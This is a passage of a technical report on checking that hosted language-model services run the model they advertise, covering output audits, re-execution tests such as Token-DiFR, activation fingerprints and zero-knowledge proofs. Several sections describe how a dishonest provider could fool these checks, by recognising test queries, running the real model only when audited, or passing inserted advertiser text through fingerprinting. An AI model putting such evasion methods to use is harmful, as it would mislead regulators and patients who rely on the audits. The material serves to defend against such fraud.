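According to the researchers, a difference in accuracy, speed or the distribution of replies shows that an endpoint does not reproduce the official service, but it doesn't show why. They report evidence of substitution only where the fingerprint matches a specific other model, and they say that even a match supports this conclusion without proving it. They call the advertised claim deceptive when the fingerprint contradicts it, but make no finding about the operator's intent.

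Their own results show why this caution is needed. In four of the 11 failures, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same developer, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A provider trying to cut costs would be unlikely to make that substitution. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with only nine billion parameters, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official service on competition mathematics. A model that small could hardly do that well, so the match is doubtful.

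The opposite error is more worrying for a medical regulator. All three services passed the fingerprint check for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37 per cent, against 84 per cent for the official service. The researchers suggest that the services may have used the advertised weights but changed the configuration to cut the model's reasoning short and save money.

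In a similar audit in late 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (*What the Middleman Delivers*, 2026) tested 20 relays (resellers that pass requests on to a model) offering GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They asked factual questions that the real model answers correctly and cheaper candidates tend to miss, and compared the scores with those of fresh answers from the official services. They flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more, though this difference could still be chance (*p* = 0.07).

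Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 pairings of relay and model, and seven gained or lost a flag. An audit result can therefore go out of date within about two weeks, or may have been partly noise. Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. The relays may have been adding a long hidden prompt, which could change the answers of even the right model, or they may have been counting tokens differently. Wu and colleagues could not tell which, and they do not claim to have identified the model behind any relay.

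### Honest variation and partial substitution

Even an honest host may add a default system prompt, choose its own temperature or penalise repeated words. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that providers' system prompts cause text-based tests to wrongly flag honest providers for substitution, and proposes fingerprinting a model by which software tools it calls. Miao and colleagues found that, for some models, a small change of settings made their test reject an unchanged model. A verifier can allow for such differences by raising the threshold, but then a small amount of real substitution may also pass.

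Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to distinguish an unusual setting from a different model. They use the claimed model's weights to score how surprising each reply is compared with what that model would typically write. An unusual setting tends to shift all the scores together, so they find the single temperature that best centres the batch. A reply from a different model tends to stand out at any temperature. They count the replies that remain more than three standard deviations above the expected score, and flag the endpoint if there are more than legitimate settings would explain. They set that limit by running the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and taking the most permissive result.

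This method detects individual odd replies rather than a shift in the average, so it avoids much of the hundredfold penalty. When substitutes supplied a tenth of the replies and each audit used 200 requests, Mei and colleagues' test had a power of at least 69 per cent in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request type. They also adapted the MMD and rank-based tests to tolerate the same range of honest settings, and both had zero power in the main comparisons at that substitution rate.

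The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on each of 26 commercial endpoints classed as honest. That classification relied on the hosts' documentation and a short check that they obeyed the temperature setting, so it is weaker evidence than an inspection of the weights. One host that openly added its own system prompt failed the test 79 to 99 per cent of the time. Those failures are false alarms only if the parties agree that a new system prompt doesn't make it a new model.

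*API-TAIL* can also fail to distinguish a model from its previous release. When the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, served from the developer's own platform and giving long replies, the test detected the substitution at most 7 per cent of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them substituted. Endpoints with 4-bit weights also usually passed when the replies were short. Scoring requires the model's weights, so a customer cannot use the method on a closed model.

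### How much weight a result can bear

Cai and colleagues concluded in 2025 that text-only tests cannot reliably detect subtle model substitution, and later work has only partly overturned that conclusion. The classifiers they trained to tell a model's replies from those of its 8-bit copies did no better than guessing. The MMD test detected 8-bit copies of smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time, a much worse result than Gao and colleagues had reported for reduced precision. On a larger model, when the copy supplied only a fifth of the replies, the test's detection rate was no higher than its 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

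Cai and colleagues got a stronger signal from log probabilities, which measure how likely each token was under the model. But the customer needs the model's weights to interpret these values, and the provider can stop returning them. Cai and colleagues found no software-only method that a customer could rely on against a determined provider, and they recommended hardware attestation. A provider that recognises the test queries can defeat any of the tests described here.

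The main argument for output tests is that they don't require the provider's cooperation. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, acknowledge this advantage but call ordinary output tests brittle. They propose a stronger check, in which a model's summaries of its reasoning carry a hidden statistical mark that an auditor can test with a secret key. This check works only if the provider takes part, and a reseller that swaps models to save money is unlikely to agree.

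Careless, crude substitution is also probably the most common kind, since a provider that expects no checks has little reason to hide it well. A few cents' worth of queries may give a customer enough evidence to choose between resellers. The regulator could use the same queries to decide when to inspect. If the medical model's answers in June differed sharply from those in March, the regulator would have good grounds to demand the company's records, even though it could not yet tell whether the cause was new weights, a new prompt or a missing space.

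## Re-running the computation

A verifier with the model's weights can run the same prompt through its own copy, with the same settings, and check whether it gets the same reply. This method, called re-execution, has long been used to check ordinary software, and it doesn't require looking for patterns across thousands of answers. But a language model often gives a different reply on the second run even when nobody has cheated, so the verifier first has to know how much difference to expect between honest runs.

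### Why the same request gives different replies

Models compute with numbers that have only a few significant digits, and the chip rounds as it adds. A chip that kept three significant digits could get two different answers when adding 1,000, 4 and 4, depending on the order. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then adds the second 4 and rounds down to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. A large model does billions of additions for every token, and their order depends on how the software divides up the work.

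*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines, 2025) showed that re-running a model can give different results mainly because the batch size varies. A batch is the group of users' requests that a server processes together, and the kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip) split long sums differently for different batch sizes. A patient's reply can therefore depend on how many other patients are asking questions at that moment. Engineers often blame the parallel design of graphics processors instead, on the theory that whichever core finishes first adds its number first. The paper showed that this is mostly wrong, since repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same bits each time.

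To see how much this matters, Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is worst in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

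To fix this, Thinking Machines proposed batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 replies were identical, but the kernels were slower. A server that handled 1,000 requests to a smaller model in 26 seconds took 55 seconds with the new kernels, and 42 after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used serving engine, built on the same work.

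Later designs try to reduce the overhead. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens in the usual way, replays them in a fixed order, and withdraws any that don't match before the user sees them. *MarginGate* (2026) found that changes caused by batching are rare and tend to occur where the two leading tokens are almost tied, so it rechecks only those steps, which made up 15 to 19 per cent of the total on two models. *CoRun* (2026) pads the work to a fixed shape, and a request produced the same tokens alone as in a batch of 32. The test replies were at most eight tokens long, too short to reveal a divergence like the one at the 103rd token in the Feynman example, but the tokens' log probabilities also matched exactly, which is better evidence that the computation was the same.

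If a provider serves its model deterministically, the verifier can compare hashes. *EigenAI* (2026) did this across two machines with Nvidia H100 chips, and the hash of the prompt, logits and tokens matched in all 10,000 runs. On the older A100 chip, the logits differed by about 0.0000001, which is enough to change the hash, so the design groups verifiers by chip type. Splitting a model across a different number of chips also changes the order of addition, and batch-invariant kernels do not solve that, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the scheduler and cache must also behave consistently, because even perfect kernels don't help if they receive different inputs.

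Exact re-execution works when both parties run the same software on the same chips in the same arrangement. A large provider may not be able to guarantee those conditions. For example, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, says the company serves Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google.

### Scoring each token against a shared seed

In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) allow for slight differences in the numbers and test whether they are small enough to have an innocent cause. Their main method, Token-DiFR, needs the weights, the reply and the provider's random seed.

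The verifier runs the prompt and the provider's finished reply through its copy of the model in one pass, rather than generating its own reply. This gives the logits at every position. The verifier judges each token given exactly the text that preceded it in the provider's reply, so a harmless difference at one token does not make the later ones look wrong. The model can also process many tokens of a finished reply at once, which typically gives three to five times the throughput of generating them.

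The verifier then recreates the random choice. vLLM, another widely used serving engine, samples by the Gumbel-Max method. For every token *i* in the vocabulary, it draws a random number *g* from a particular bell-shaped but lopsided distribution, multiplies it by the temperature *T*, and adds the result to the token's logit ℓ:

*z*ᵢ = ℓᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

The sampler picks the token with the highest total *z*. Over many draws, it picks each token at a rate that matches its probability. The seed determines all the noise, so a verifier who knows the seed can regenerate the noise.

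Suppose the medical model is about to name a headache remedy at temperature 1, and the verifier computes the following:

| Token | Verifier's logit | Noise from the seed | Total | Gap if the provider returned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| paracetamol | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| ibuprofen | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0 |
| aspirin | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 2.6 |

The verifier expects "ibuprofen", even though "paracetamol" has the highest logit, because adding the noise gives "ibuprofen" the highest total. The score for each position is the gap between the highest total and the total of the token that the provider returned. If the provider returned "paracetamol", the gap is 0.2, which a rounding difference could occasionally explain. If it returned "aspirin", the gap is 2.6, which would require a rounding difference 13 times as large. If the agreed sampling rules would have excluded the provider's token,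 the gap is infinite, and the verifier replaces it with a fixed maximum.

Honest runs occasionally produce large gaps too, so a single one is not proof. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, Karvonen and colleagues recorded gaps above 0.12 about once in 1,000 tokens and above 1.9 about once in 10,000. With a 4-bit copy of the model, gaps exceeded 1.0 about once in 100 tokens and 2.7 about once in 1,000. The verifier therefore averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set on trusted machines.

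The customer or regulator should choose the seed, because a provider that could choose it might try many seeds until one produced the reply it wanted. A verifier who doesn't know the seed can only measure how surprising the reply is on average, which is much easier to fake. Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a 4-bit copy of a model to 0.89, which made its replies no more surprising than the original's. The test that didn't use the seed then did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the copy.

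### How much the test can detect

In the experiments, three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B) each answered 2,000 prompts with replies of up to 512 tokens. The honest configurations varied the chip (Nvidia's H200 or the older A100), the number of chips, and the serving software. Each faulty configuration changed one thing, such as the precision of the weights, the precision of the cache that stores earlier tokens' intermediate results, the temperature, or the seed. Karvonen and colleagues did not test a completely different model, though that should be easier to detect than a lower-precision copy of the right one.

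They report that over 98 per cent of tokens matched between an honest provider and the verifier, though their detailed results include a 97 per cent match for Qwen3-30B-A3B on A100 chips. The faulty configurations also matched most of the time, which is why the test needs so much text. Even the 4-bit copies produced the expected token in 92 or 93 per cent of positions, because at most points in a sentence one token is much more likely than the others.

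In its headline result, Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty batch scores worse than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Because AUC averages over all possible thresholds, it can make a test look better than it is at the low false-alarm rates that accusations require. When Karvonen and colleagues counted only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent, the AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B was 0.977 at 300 tokens and reached 1.000 at 1,000 tokens. Detecting an 8-bit cache, a subtler change, took about 10,000 tokens.

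Two faults were even harder to detect: a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, and a simulated bug that made the software choose at random between the two most likely tokens 1 per cent of the time. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ordinary average gap did not reliably reveal either fault when the honest runs came from a mixture of chips and layouts. Averaging only the most extreme gaps did reveal the bug within 10,000 tokens. When the verifier used the same chips, layout and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the smallest faults.

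Changing the serving software caused the most awkward result. With vLLM on matching H200 chips, 99.9 per cent of Qwen3-30B-A3B's tokens agreed. When Hugging Face's software ran the same weights at the same precision, only about 95 per cent did. Among tokens that the sampling rules allowed, the average gap was 0.06, slightly larger than the 4-bit copy's 0.05. The test could still distinguish the 4-bit copy, perhaps because the copy produced forbidden tokens nearly five times as often. But when the honest group included Hugging Face's runs, the test was poor at detecting an 8-bit cache.

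Karvonen and colleagues don't know whether the model's architecture or the software causes the differences, and they left Hugging Face out of their main results. They leave it to the user to decide whether such differences are acceptable noise. A regulator would therefore have to decide how large a difference can be before the model no longer counts as the same. If the regulator and the company agree to treat both programs as honest, the company could also shrink its cache without being noticed. With a stricter limit, the regulator would catch that, but might also flag the company for moving to new servers.

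Speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up generation, complicates the test further. A small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them, often doubling or tripling the speed. In the standard version, the large model's logits and the shared noise do not fully determine the result, so *FlashProve-Next* allows only a version in which they do. Karvonen and colleagues sketch a check for the standard version, in which the server records how it chose each token, but they haven't tested it.

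### Fingerprints of the activations

When the provider and verifier arrive at the same token, Token-DiFR gets almost no information from it. The activations, the intermediate numbers inside the model, carry more information because a change in the weights alters them even when the output token stays the same. Sending all the activations would take thousands of numbers per token, so researchers have looked for ways to send a short fingerprint instead.

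*TOPLOC* (2025) records the largest activations in the model's final hidden layer and packs them into a 258-byte fingerprint for every 32 tokens. The verifier runs the finished reply through its own copy of the model and compares the activations with the fingerprints. In the paper's own tests, the method detected changes to the model, the prompt or the precision every time, with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues say that its single threshold for all models fails on smaller deviations such as quantisation. A separate classifier they trained on the same fingerprints easily detected 4-bit weights, so the weakness seems to be in the threshold.

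In Activation-DiFR, the provider and the verifier each multiply their list of activations by the same random matrix, which they generate from a shared seed. This reduces thousands of numbers to a handful, such as eight, and usually keeps the distance between two lists roughly the same. The verifier then measures the distance between the provider's short list and its own. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999, and four were enough at the stricter false-alarm rate. Detecting an 8-bit cache took 16 to 20 tokens. For the same accuracy, the provider sent 25 to 75 per cent less data than with *TOPLOC*.

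At that sensitivity the verifier can judge each reply separately. Token-DiFR tests a whole batch of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens together, so if the company used a 4-bit copy for one patient in ten, the replies from the original model would make the copy harder to detect. A fingerprint can show which replies came from the copy, so the verifier can use random spot checks, which take less computation.

But an activation fingerprint shows only that the model could have processed the text, not that the model wrote it. Suppose the company has a cheap model or an advertiser write "take two of our own-brand tablets", then runs that sentence through the approved medical model and saves the activations. The verifier runs the same sentence through the same model, gets the same activations, and accepts the reply. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*,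 call this a proof of reconstructability rather than of authentic generation. Token-DiFR detects this, because the advertiser's words would not be the ones that the seed selects.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that a company hoping to save money would still have to run the right model to make the fingerprints. This is a weaker deterrent than it sounds, because models process existing text much faster than they generate new text. It does not deter a company that is willing to pay to change what patients are told. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods together where the stakes are high.

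Some schemes ask for a fingerprint only after the provider has replied, so a dishonest provider can serve everyone from a cheap model and run the advertised one only when somebody asks. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, April 2026) describes a variant in which the provider must commit to the fingerprint before anyone asks for it. A sparse autoencoder, a small additional network, converts the activations at each token into a long list of features, most of which are zero. The provider keeps the 32 strongest, puts them in a Merkle tree, and publishes the root with the reply. The verifier then opens a few random positions and compares them with stored readings from 96 test prompts.

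Liu tried 17 ways of substituting another model on three small open models, the largest with nine billion parameters, and the test rejected them all. The attempt closest to passing scored 2.78 times the threshold. Committing added at most 2.1 per cent to the running time in batches of 32, but 18.5 per cent for single requests. The false-alarm rate is less certain. None of 112 honest samples crossed the threshold on the smallest model, but Liu set that threshold at the largest honest score, and puts the upper limit on the true rate at 2.6 per cent.

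The commitment does not prove that the features came from the text that the user received. A provider could send replies from a cheaper model while running the advertised one alongside to produce the commitments. On Liu's machines this took 97 per cent as long as serving the advertised model honestly, so there was little to gain, but Liu warns that the figure comes from one setup and ignores ways of sharing the work. Liu also does not claim that the test would detect a fully retrained model. One practical advantage of the test is that the verifier compares features with a published library instead of running the model, though somebody with the weights still has to build that library honestly.

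### Faults in real services

Providers also make mistakes, and these are easier to document than fraud. Moonshot AI, which developed the open model Kimi K2, noticed that the model handled tool calls badly when other companies hosted it. A tool call is a message the model outputs to run a piece of software, such as a web search. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and checks whether the model calls a tool in the same cases as on Moonshot's own service, and whether the calls are correctly formatted.

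In November 2025, repeated runs of the September version of K2 on Moonshot AI's own service agreed with one another about 84 per cent of the time on a measure that combines missed and unnecessary tool calls. Moonshot therefore accepted any host that scored above 80 per cent. Most hosts passed, but Groq scored 70 per cent and Nebius 51. Several hosts that passed had formatting errors in more than a quarter of their calls, while all of Groq's calls were valid.

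None of this shows that a host changed the weights. In *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer writing for the vLLM project first got 218 valid tool calls from K2, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. The serving engine had left out the marker that prompts the model to begin its reply and had inserted stray code into the prompt wherever an earlier message was empty. Its parser had also discarded calls with unexpected labels. Fixing these problems raised the number to about 1,000. Most of the remaining errors were calls to tools the user hadn't offered, which Moonshot blocks with an additional program.

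Token-DiFR should find the prompt faults, because a verifier using the correct prompt would expect different tokens. Karvonen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tested five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0, where no seed is necessary. Groq's replies were close to full precision, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit weights it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, and the last two were using an older prompt format. Token-DiFR would have missed the parser fault, which took effect after the model had generated its tokens.

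A host can evade a temperature-0 test by handling those requests differently, but the test finds honest mistakes quickly and with little computation. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes Moonshot's newer set of benchmarks, which takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each.

A developer can miss problems in its own service for a long time, as Anthropic did in August and September 2025. One fault was in the step that picks the next token. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and a compiler bug sometimes made it miss the most likely one. This happened only with certain batch sizes and settings, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two larger models. Its evaluations had not detected the decline users were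 reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

Re-execution works whether or not the final answer is good. Whenever the seed would have selected the missing token, the server had to return a different one, and Token-DiFR would have recorded a gap. Anthropic could run this check on its own traffic because it has the weights.

Another of the faults sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour. At 0.8 per cent, a random sample of 300 requests has about a 91 per cent chance of including at least one misrouted request. Whether Token-DiFR would have detected the misrouting depends on how much those servers' logits differed from the intended servers' logits, which Anthropic does not say.

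### Who can hold the weights

Anyone can re-run an open model. For a closed model, Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods let the provider check itself but do not let customers check the provider. The regulator of the medical model has the same problem as customers and needs someone to run the approved weights on its behalf.

The company could give the weights to an auditor that both sides trust, or the two sides could set up a sealed facility. Rinberg and colleagues describe a verification server whose hardware and software are isolated from the machines serving users. In the regulator's case, the company might load its weights onto such a server in a locked room, and the server would check them against the commitment made in March. The regulator would supply prompts, replies and seeds from its own undercover accounts, and only the scores would leave the room. The same check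 can limit how much of the weights a compromised server could send out hidden in ordinary replies. For one model, Rinberg and colleagues put that limit at less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic.

Re-running 10,000 tokens would take a few cents' worth of computing, at the few dollars per million tokens that Karvonen and colleagues quote for generation. The main expense would be the facility, which both sides would have to trust. The company has to believe that the weights cannot get out, and the regulator has to believe that nobody has tampered with the machine. Zero-knowledge proofs would let the weights stay with the company but would require far more computation.

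## Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

With a zero-knowledge proof, the company could run the medical model on its own machines, keep the weights secret, and still give the regulator a certificate for a particular reply. The certificate supports a narrow claim, which Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, set out exactly. Four things are public: the architecture A (the layout of the model without its weights), the input x, the output y, and the commitment c that the company published in March. The proof shows that

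there exist weights W and a random value r such that Commit(W, r) = c and A(W, x) = y.

Proving only that W and r exist can be too weak. Some commitments hide their contents so completely that every possible set of weights has some r that fits c, even though nobody could compute it. Designers therefore require the prover to show that it knew W and r.

Completeness means that a company that ran A with the committed weights can produce a proof the regulator will accept. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), a proof system for language models, allows for a very rare exception when the regulator's random number causes a division by zero, which never happened in the paper's experiments. Soundness means that if y is not what the committed weights produce from x, the company has only a negligible chance of making an acceptable proof, provided it cannot break the underlying cryptography.

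Cryptographers define zero knowledge using a simulator, a program that has A, x, y and c but no access to the weights. If the simulator can produce proofs that nobody can tell from real ones, then real proofs reveal nothing about the weights beyond what was already public. The simulator could not fool a real verifier, because it works by choosing the verifier's random challenges in advance, which no real prover can do.

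This secrecy covers only the proof. The replies still reveal something about the model, and the company still reads every prompt. Allen and colleagues point out that people in the cryptocurrency industry often call a proof "ZK" when they mean only that it is short. A short proof may not hide anything, so a company should check that a proof is zero-knowledge before using it on secret weights.

### Turning a model into whole-number arithmetic

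These proof systems work in a finite field, which here means whole numbers modulo a prime. Modulo 101, 60 + 50 is 9, and −3 is the same as 98. Real systems use primes of about 254 bits, so the numbers in a model never wrap round by accident.

A model's weights are fractions, so the prover first converts them to fixed-point numbers. Sun and colleagues multiply every value by 65,536 and round, which turns a weight of 0.137 into 8,978. The product of two such numbers carries the factor of 65,536 twice, so the prover has to divide it by 65,536 and round again. Rounded division is awkward to express with field additions and multiplications. In *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, the prover supplies the result and proves that it is correct, instead of computing it inside the proof. For instance, to show that 17 divided by 5 rounds to 3, the prover only has to show that 17 − 5 × 3 lies between −2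 and 2.

The proof uses whole-number arithmetic, in which sums come out the same in any order, so it avoids the rounding differences that complicate re-execution. Those differences return when the company uses ordinary floating-point software to serve patients.

### Checking a sum without adding it up

Most of a model's computation is matrix multiplication, and every entry in a matrix product is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol lets a prover convince a verifier of a sum's value while the verifier does very little of the addition.

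Take a table with four entries, 0, 1, 2 and 6, and number them in binary: 00, 01, 10 and 11. The polynomial

g(a, b) = 2a + 3ab + b

gives the right entry for each pair of binary digits a and b. For example, g(1, 1) = 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. It also has values at points that are not in the table, such as a = 5 and b = 7, and the protocol depends on these. All the arithmetic here is modulo 101.

The prover claims that the four entries add up to 9.

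1. The prover adds over b only, leaving the first variable open, and sends g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 7X + 1. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 1 and 8, and confirms that they add up to 9.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge, 5. Since 7 × 5 + 1 = 36, the prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 36.
3. The prover sends g(5, Y) = 10 + 16Y. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 10 and 26, and confirms that they add up to 36.
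4. The verifier picks another challenge, 7. The prover's polynomial gives 10 + 112 = 122, which is 21 modulo 101. The verifier works out g(5, 7) = 10 + 105 + 7 = 122 = 21 and accepts.

Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the sum is 10. If it sends the true polynomial 7X + 1, the values at 0 and 1 add up to 9 and the verifier rejects. So it sends 8X + 1, whose values, 1 and 9, add up to 10. At the challenge 5 this gives 41, although the true value is 36. The prover must justify 41 in the next round, so it sends 10 + 21Y, whose values at 0 and 1, 10 and 31, add up to 41. At the challenge 7 this gives 157, or 56 modulo 101. The verifier rejects because g(5, 7) is 21, not 56.

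The lie would have survived if the first challenge had been 0, the only point where 8X + 1 and 7X + 1 agree. The prover has one chance in 101 of escaping detection this way in each round, so its overall chance is at most 2 in 101. In general, the chance is at most the sum of the degrees of the polynomials in each round, divided by the size of the field (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference*). With a 254-bit prime, this is negligible. There is one round for each binary digit in the index, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds.

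To check a matrix product, the prover and verifier treat all three matrices as tables with polynomials like g. If even one entry of the claimed product is wrong, its polynomial differs from the correct one almost everywhere, so the verifier only needs to test one random point. The correct value there is a sum of products of entries from the two input matrices, and sumcheck reduces it to one value from each input's polynomial. Proving the product this way takes much less arithmetic than computing it. One product in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, requires about 75 million multiplications for a 32-token text, while the proof requires work in proportion to the 2.4 million entries of the two inputs. Qu and colleagues cut the time for proving this product from 0.25 to 0.037 seconds on a single processor thread, partly by taking advantage of how small the rounded numbers are.

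In the last step of the example, the verifier worked out g(5, 7) from the table. The regulator can't do that for the company's weights, so the company uses a polynomial commitment. This lets it reveal the value at a random point such as (5, 7) and prove briefly that the value is right, without showing the table. Plain sumcheck messages, such as 7X + 1, would still leak a little information about the entries, so zero-knowledge versions mask the messages with random numbers.

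### Lookup tables for the other steps

Between matrix products, a transformer (the standard design for language models) applies functions such as exponentials, which are awkward to express as additions and multiplications. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) notes that these functions often account for most of the computation needed for a proof. The usual solution is a public table, often with 65,536 rows, that lists every permitted input with its output. The prover shows that each input–output pair it used is in the table.

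Sun and colleagues turn this into another sum. Suppose the table contains 1, 2 and 3, and the prover used 2, 2 and 3. For a random β from the verifier,

1/(β+2) + 1/(β+2) + 1/(β+3) = 0/(β+1) + 2/(β+2) + 1/(β+3).

The numerators on the right count how often the prover used each row. If the prover had used 4, which isn't in the table, the left side would contain 1/(β+4), and no choice of counts could make the two sides equal except at a few unlucky values of β. Sumcheck then verifies the sums.

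A single lookup table would be too large for softmax, the function that turns a row of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Models use it in every layer to set how much each earlier token influences the current one. Each share depends on every score in the row, so a table covering all combinations of 32 sixteen-bit scores would need 2⁵¹² entries. Sun and colleagues instead split each score into digits and use a small table for each digit, which works because, for example, exp(−12.34) = exp(−12) × exp(−0.34). They then check that each row of shares adds up to 1 within a small tolerance.

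### Joining the layers and removing the conversation

The verifier starts from the claimed output. Sumcheck turns a claim about one layer's output into a claim about its input, which is the previous layer's output. This repeats until the claim is about x, which the verifier already has. Cryptographers call this layer-by-layer method GKR, after its inventors' initials.

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately, so that many machines can work at once. The prover commits to the numbers passing between layers, and the verifier checks that each layer's output matches the next layer's input. The error probabilities of the separate proofs add up. For a 32-layer model, Wang puts the total at about 3 × 10⁻³⁷, if the cryptographic assumptions hold.

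So far the verifier has had to send challenges as the proof goes along, because a prover who knew them in advance could cheat. For example, a prover who knew that the first challenge would be 5 could claim a sum of 10 and send 63X + 24. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 10 modulo 101, and its value at 5 is 36, the true value, so the prover could answer honestly from then on and never be caught.

The Fiat–Shamir transform removes the need for a conversation without giving the prover that advantage. The prover computes each challenge as a hash of the public statement and every message so far, so changing a message to suit a challenge also changes the challenge. The prover can still try different messages in private, and modulo 101 it would need only about 50 attempts to get a false sum accepted, which is another reason to use enormous primes. The result is a single file that anyone can check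 later. For zkGPT, it is 101 kilobytes.

### What one proof costs

| Source | Computation | Hardware | Proving | Checking | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 2 13B, 2,048 tokens | One Nvidia A100 | 803 s | 3.95 s | 188 kB |
| Qu and colleagues | GPT-2, 32 tokens | 16-core processor | 21.8 s | 0.35 s | 101 kB |
| Wang | One layer of a small GPT-2 variant, width 128 | One processor | 94.2 s | About 1.7 s for the attention part | 5.7 kB |

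The company also has to commit to the weights once, which took Sun and colleagues 986 seconds for the 13-billion-parameter model. Proving time grew more slowly than model size, increasing about tenfold in one family of models when the number of parameters increased a hundredfold. Even so, 13 billion parameters is small compared with the 235 billion in the open model used in the Feynman experiment.

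Qu and colleagues also ran zkLLM on GPT-2, which took 15.8 seconds on an A100. Their system, zkGPT, was slightly slower, but the A100 has about 30 times the computing power of the processor they used for zkGPT. Lookups took more than half of zkGPT's time.

The evidence for NanoZK is thinner. Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128, while GPT-2 has a width of 768. The proving times for the full model are projections of about 14 minutes if one graphics processor proves the layers in turn and 2 minutes on 12 processors. Oddly, the time for the part of the layer outside attention stays at 6.3 seconds from width 64 to width 768, which Wang attributes to a circuit with a fixed number of rows. In GPT-2 that part has about 4.7 million weights, and the circuit has 131,072 rows, so each row would have to handle about 36 weights. This measurement should be checked independently before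 anyone extrapolates from it.

### Does a long answer take 18 days?

A model writes one token at a time. If each token needed its own 803-second proof, a 2,000-token answer from the 13-billion-parameter model would take 18.6 days to prove.

That multiplication is wrong because the 803 seconds already cover 2,048 tokens. The prover can get the logits for every position in one pass over the finished text, as the verifier does in Token-DiFR. If the prompt and answer together fit within 2,048 tokens, the proof takes a little over 13 minutes.

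The single pass shows only what the model would have predicted at each point. If the proof covered only this pass, the company could insert an advertiser's sentence and still produce a valid proof of its logits, just as it could with an activation fingerprint. The proof must also show that each token follows from the logits under the agreed sampling rule and seed. At temperature 0, that means showing no other token scored higher. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000, so a 2,000-token answer needs 64 million comparisons. The attention steps in the same pass involve about 6.7 billion scores, each of which already needs several lookups, so the comparisons should add relatively little work.

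Inference on longer texts is harder to prove. Doubling the length quadruples the number of attention scores. The proof must also cover all the hidden tokens a reasoning model writes before its visible reply, and there may be many thousands of them.

The thirteen-minute proof takes more than a thousand times as long as running the same pass on an A100, which can finish in well under a second. Anchuri and colleagues describe a slowdown of this order of magnitude as typical for this kind of proof.

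### Proving every reply, or only some

If each proof takes 803 seconds, proving a million replies a day would keep about 9,300 A100s running continuously. One A100 could prove a random sample of 300 replies in 67 hours, which would give a 95 per cent chance of catching a company that had tampered with 1 per cent of its replies. For most purposes, sampling is the better choice. It becomes impractical only when tampering is very rare. Catching tampering that affects one reply in a million would require three million checks, or 76 years of A100 time.

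The proofs needn't delay answers. Gong and colleagues describe a service that replies immediately and later proves only the calls an auditor selects, by re-running them from its records. Qu and colleagues suggest that regulators query a service anonymously, demand proofs of the answers, and penalise a company that cannot supply them. Late proof is safer here than with fingerprints, because a company that has already sent a false reply cannot make a valid proof for it. Sampling deters companies from sending false replies, but it doesn't check advice before patients act on it.

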